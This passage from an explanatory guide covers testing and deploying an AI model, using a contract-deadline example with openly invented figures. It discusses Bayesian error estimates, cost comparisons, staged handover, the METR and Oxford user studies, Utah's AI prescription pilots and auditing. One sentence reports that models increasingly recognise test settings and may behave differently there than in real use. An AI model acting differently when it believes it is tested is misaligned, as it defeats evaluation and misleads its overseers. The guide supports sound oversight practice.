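The company can now compare the model with its present way of working, in which lawyers write the memos. For each option, it multiplies the expected number of errors in each class by their average cost, then adds the cost of people's time:

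annual cost = critical errors × $20,000 + material errors × $500 + lawyers' hours × $100

In the company's earlier comparison, the lawyers missed one deadline in 200, or 20 a year. If they also make a material error in 3% of memos, their errors cost $460,000 a year. Their 3,000 hours cost another $300,000, for a total of $760,000. At a rate of 4%, the model's material errors cost $80,000 a year.

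The model's rate of critical errors is difficult to estimate. Zero is too optimistic, and treating the upper limit of 1.5% as the expected rate is too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious figures may backfire when used to make a decision, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism accumulates when someone combines several upper limits. Comparing the model's upper limit with the lawyers' best estimate would also unfairly favor the lawyers.

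Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate that combines the test results with what the company already knows, such as how often earlier versions missed deadlines. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on which starting assumption the company chooses. Two standard ones, both meant to be neutral, give estimates of about 0.5% and 0.25% after 200 clean cases. The company can try both, along with the upper limit, to see whether its decision would change.

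In a third option, the model writes the memos and a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each, checking only the deadline against the contract. These checks take 1,000 hours a year. The table assumes the lawyer catches 80% of the wrong deadlines.

| Model's rate of critical errors | Model alone | Model, with a lawyer checking deadlines | Lawyers write the memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $280,000 | $220,000 | $760,000 |
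| 0.5% | $480,000 | $260,000 | $760,000 |
| 1.5% | $1,280,000 | $420,000 | $760,000 |

Using the model alone would probably save money, but it could cost $520,000 a year more than the lawyers do. The two options cost the same if the model misses 34 deadlines a year, a rate of 0.85%. By the rule of three, about 350 contracts without a critical error would rule out a higher rate, so the company would need only 150 more such contracts.

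With the deadline check, the model is the cheapest option in every row. The check pays for itself if it prevents at least five missed deadlines a year, which it does when the model gets more than about six wrong (0.16%). The company would need more than 1,900 cases without an error to show that the model's error rate is below 0.16%, so it should keep the check for now.

The lawyers' error rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only one missed deadline in 200. The International Network recommends that human baselines be statistically robust too. If the lawyers' true rate were 0.1%, near the bottom of its interval, their work would cost $440,000 a year. The model with the deadline check would still cost slightly less, even at the upper limit of its own interval.

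The conclusion depends more on how well the lawyer checks. If the lawyer caught only half of the wrong deadlines, the model with the check could cost $780,000 a year at its upper limit, more than the present arrangement. The company should test the 15-minute check with planted errors before relying on it.

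## Moving from a test to real use

The company decides to let the new version of the model write the memos and to have a lawyer spend 15 minutes checking each deadline. It based this decision on 200 contracts, one version of the model and people who knew they were taking part in a test. All of these change in daily use. The company's figures below are again invented.

### Why a good result may not carry over

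In the test, every memo came from the same carefully worded instructions. Once managers can use the model themselves, they will also ask their own questions. A manager who types "When does the Northgate contract run out?" may get a correct answer, 31 December 2027, but not learn that the last day to give notice is four months earlier.

The contracts change too. Suppose the model gives a wrong deadline in 0.25% of memos, or ten a year. The company then buys a foreign firm, and a tenth of its contracts are now of a kind that the model gets wrong 5% of the time. The overall rate rises to 0.725%, or 29 wrong deadlines a year, although the model hasn't changed. The supplier may also replace the model, and the test result then applies to a system the company no longer uses.

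Reviewers can become less careful as errors become rarer. If 0.5% of memos have a wrong deadline, a lawyer who checks 20 memos a day will get one about every ten working days. After two weeks without an error, the lawyer may be tempted to glance at the date and skip the search for amendments. Planting a few errors each month would show whether the lawyer still catches 80% of them.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. This matters more for tests of dangerous behaviour than for tests of contract deadlines, but the company should still send test contracts to the model through the same software and in the same format as ordinary ones, because doing so takes little effort.

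### Testing people together with the model

A model that does well when tested alone may still be little help to the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in an Oxford-led study of 1,298 people in the UK, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

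The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Task | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
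| Name at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly better than people using a model |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people using a model |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, far less often than when given the full scenario, and participants often left it out of their answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 39%. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage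 in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted these failures. Models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had another model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

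The data are from August to October 2024, so the percentages are out of date, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were not ill and may have tried less hard than real patients, though this applies to the control group as well. Even so, a current model's exam score can't show how well people use it.

The contract company can run a similar test in an afternoon. It gives 20 managers five correct memos each and asks them to enter the last day for notice in a calendar. Suppose six of the 100 entries are wrong because the manager entered the contract's end date instead. At that rate, managers would get 240 deadlines a year wrong even with correct memos, four times as many as the model would at the upper limit of its error rate. The company could prevent most of these mistakes by having software copy the date into the calendar.

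### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge whether a model helps them, so its effect needs to be measured. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who submitted 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

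That result applied to early-2025 tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back those three, the trial will find no benefit, although AI would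 save 15% of the developer's time overall.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are probably too low. It considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), produced speed-ups of 5% to 25% under different assumptions, some deliberately favourable to AI.

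Some selection had already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the slowdown may not apply to all of the developers' work. But selection does not explain why they misjudged the tasks they did submit. METR (2026) still uses surveys, which it considers flawed but useful alongside other evidence.

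The company's plan depends on an untested estimate of this kind, that checking a deadline takes 15 minutes. To test it, the company can randomly assign contracts to lawyers who check a model's memo and lawyers who write their own, then record the hours. It should do this soon, before the lawyers become unwilling to work without the model. If the check takes 30 minutes, it will cost $200,000 a year instead of $100,000, but the plan would still be cheaper than having lawyers write every memo.

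### Handing over the work in stages

The company can limit the damage from a misleading test by giving the model responsibility gradually. The company sets the conditions for each step in advance, as it did with the pass mark.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving forward | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Lawyers write the memos as before. The model writes its own, which nobody uses | At most five wrong deadlines in two months (about 670 memos) | More than five: revise the instructions and start again |
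| Every case reviewed | Managers receive the model's memo after a lawyer has checked the deadline | No wrong deadlines in about 2,350 memos, and lawyers still catch 80% of planted errors | Three or more wrong deadlines in a month: return to parallel running |
| Random sample reviewed | Managers receive the memo directly. Lawyers read 10% of the contracts in full | None, as this is the last stage | One wrong deadline in the sample: review every case again |

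During parallel running, a program compares the lawyer's deadline for each contract with the model's, and a second lawyer settles any difference. This stage uses real, current contracts but puts nobody at risk. It can still miss errors that the first lawyer and the model share, so the second lawyer should also read a few contracts where their deadlines match.

The company allows up to five wrong deadlines at this stage because a lawyer will check every memo in the next stage. A model with an error rate of 0.25% would almost certainly pass, while one with a 1.5% rate would pass only about 7% of the time. If the company allowed no errors, the better model would fail about four times in five.

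The condition for ending the review of every memo is much stricter. By the rule of three, the company needs about 1,900 memos without an error to justify dropping the deadline check, or 2,350 if lawyers catch only 80% of errors. That is seven months' work. Even a model with an error rate of 0.1% would have only about a 15% chance of completing that many memos without a detected error. The company may therefore keep reviewing every memo for years, which is reasonable when the check costs less than the mistakes it might prevent.

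A sample also takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose the error rate rises to 1% after the company stops reviewing every memo. The monthly sample of 33 memos has a 28% chance of including a wrong deadline, and three months of samples have a 63% chance. By then, the model will have produced about ten wrong deadlines, at a cost of $200,000. The company should therefore start with a larger sample and reduce it gradually.

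### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a staged handover of this kind in Utah. Its AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments to adults, based on a questionnaire and images of the face. It can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

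For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every decision afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's own description, reports slightly different details, with two physicians independently approving each of the first 100 prescriptions and a final sample of 10% a month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

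With these numbers, the test can detect a poor system but not a rare danger. If the AI's true agreement rate were 90%, it would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100. At 96%, about the rate the company reports from earlier cases, the chance would be 79%. But a physician who sees the AI's choice first may simply accept it. The 95% target would be easier to interpret if two dermatologists had first prescribed separately for the same patients. If they agreed with each other only 85% of the time, 95% agreement with the AI could mean that physicians were deferring to it.

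The table shows what a run without serious adverse events would establish. It includes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions.

| Pilot | Patients without a serious event | Upper limit of the true rate | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, end of first stage | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Acne, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
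| Renewals, end of first stage | 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Renewals, end of second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

In the final stage, the number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage sampled. Suppose the acne app issues 200 prescriptions a month and 2% of them are wrong. A 10% sample is 20 prescriptions, which has a 33% chance of including a wrong one. If the app issued 1,000 a month, a 10% sample would be 100 prescriptions, and the chance would be 87%. Both figures assume that the physician recognises every wrong prescription.

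This design is defensible for mild acne because the short list of topical treatments limits how much harm an error can do. Patients can also message a physician, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm. The same numbers would not be enough for riskier medicines.

The renewal pilot has larger samples, but its list of 192 drugs includes blood thinners. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists measures such as agreement with physicians but sets no pass marks. It also provides for regular updates to the system, so results from the first 250 patients may apply to an older version. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend that pilot, according to Hooper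 Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026).

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of any handover that ends with people checking only a sample of the system's work. Continuous review does not fully solve the problem, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking carefully. But the objection is a good reason to set conditions for restoring human review as well as for reducing it. The acne targets that ABC News lists are all conditions for reducing it.

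### Auditing after release

An audit has to include a random sample, because people complain only about errors they notice. A manager will report a misspelled name the same day, but if a memo gives a deadline that is a month too late, the error may go unnoticed until the real deadline has passed, perhaps a year after the memo. A patient whose acne cream doesn't work may stop using it without telling anyone.

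Complaints are still worth investigating because they can reveal a serious fault quickly, but the company should count them separately. Suppose its lawyers find two wrong deadlines in 400 randomly chosen memos and 12 in 30 memos that managers complained about. The random sample gives an error rate of 0.5%, or about 20 wrong deadlines a year. Combining the two groups would raise the estimate to 14 in 430, or 3.3%, which is about 130 a year.

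A computer should draw the sample after the memos are finished, so nobody can take extra care with the chosen ones. As with the reference answers, the auditing lawyer should write down the deadline before opening the memo.

Some changes call for a new test without waiting for the audit to find errors.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, provider, instructions or tools | The model on private contracts, followed by a period of parallel running |
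| New type of contract, language or country | The model on a random sample of the new contracts |
| New users, or a new use for the memos | Those users together with the model |
| New reviewers, or less time per check | The reviewers, with planted errors |

The company can check for unannounced updates by running the model on the same 50 private contracts every month. An update that makes the model get 10% of deadlines wrong would almost certainly show up in that test, but one that raises the error rate from 0.25% to 1% probably wouldn't, so the monthly test can't replace the audit.
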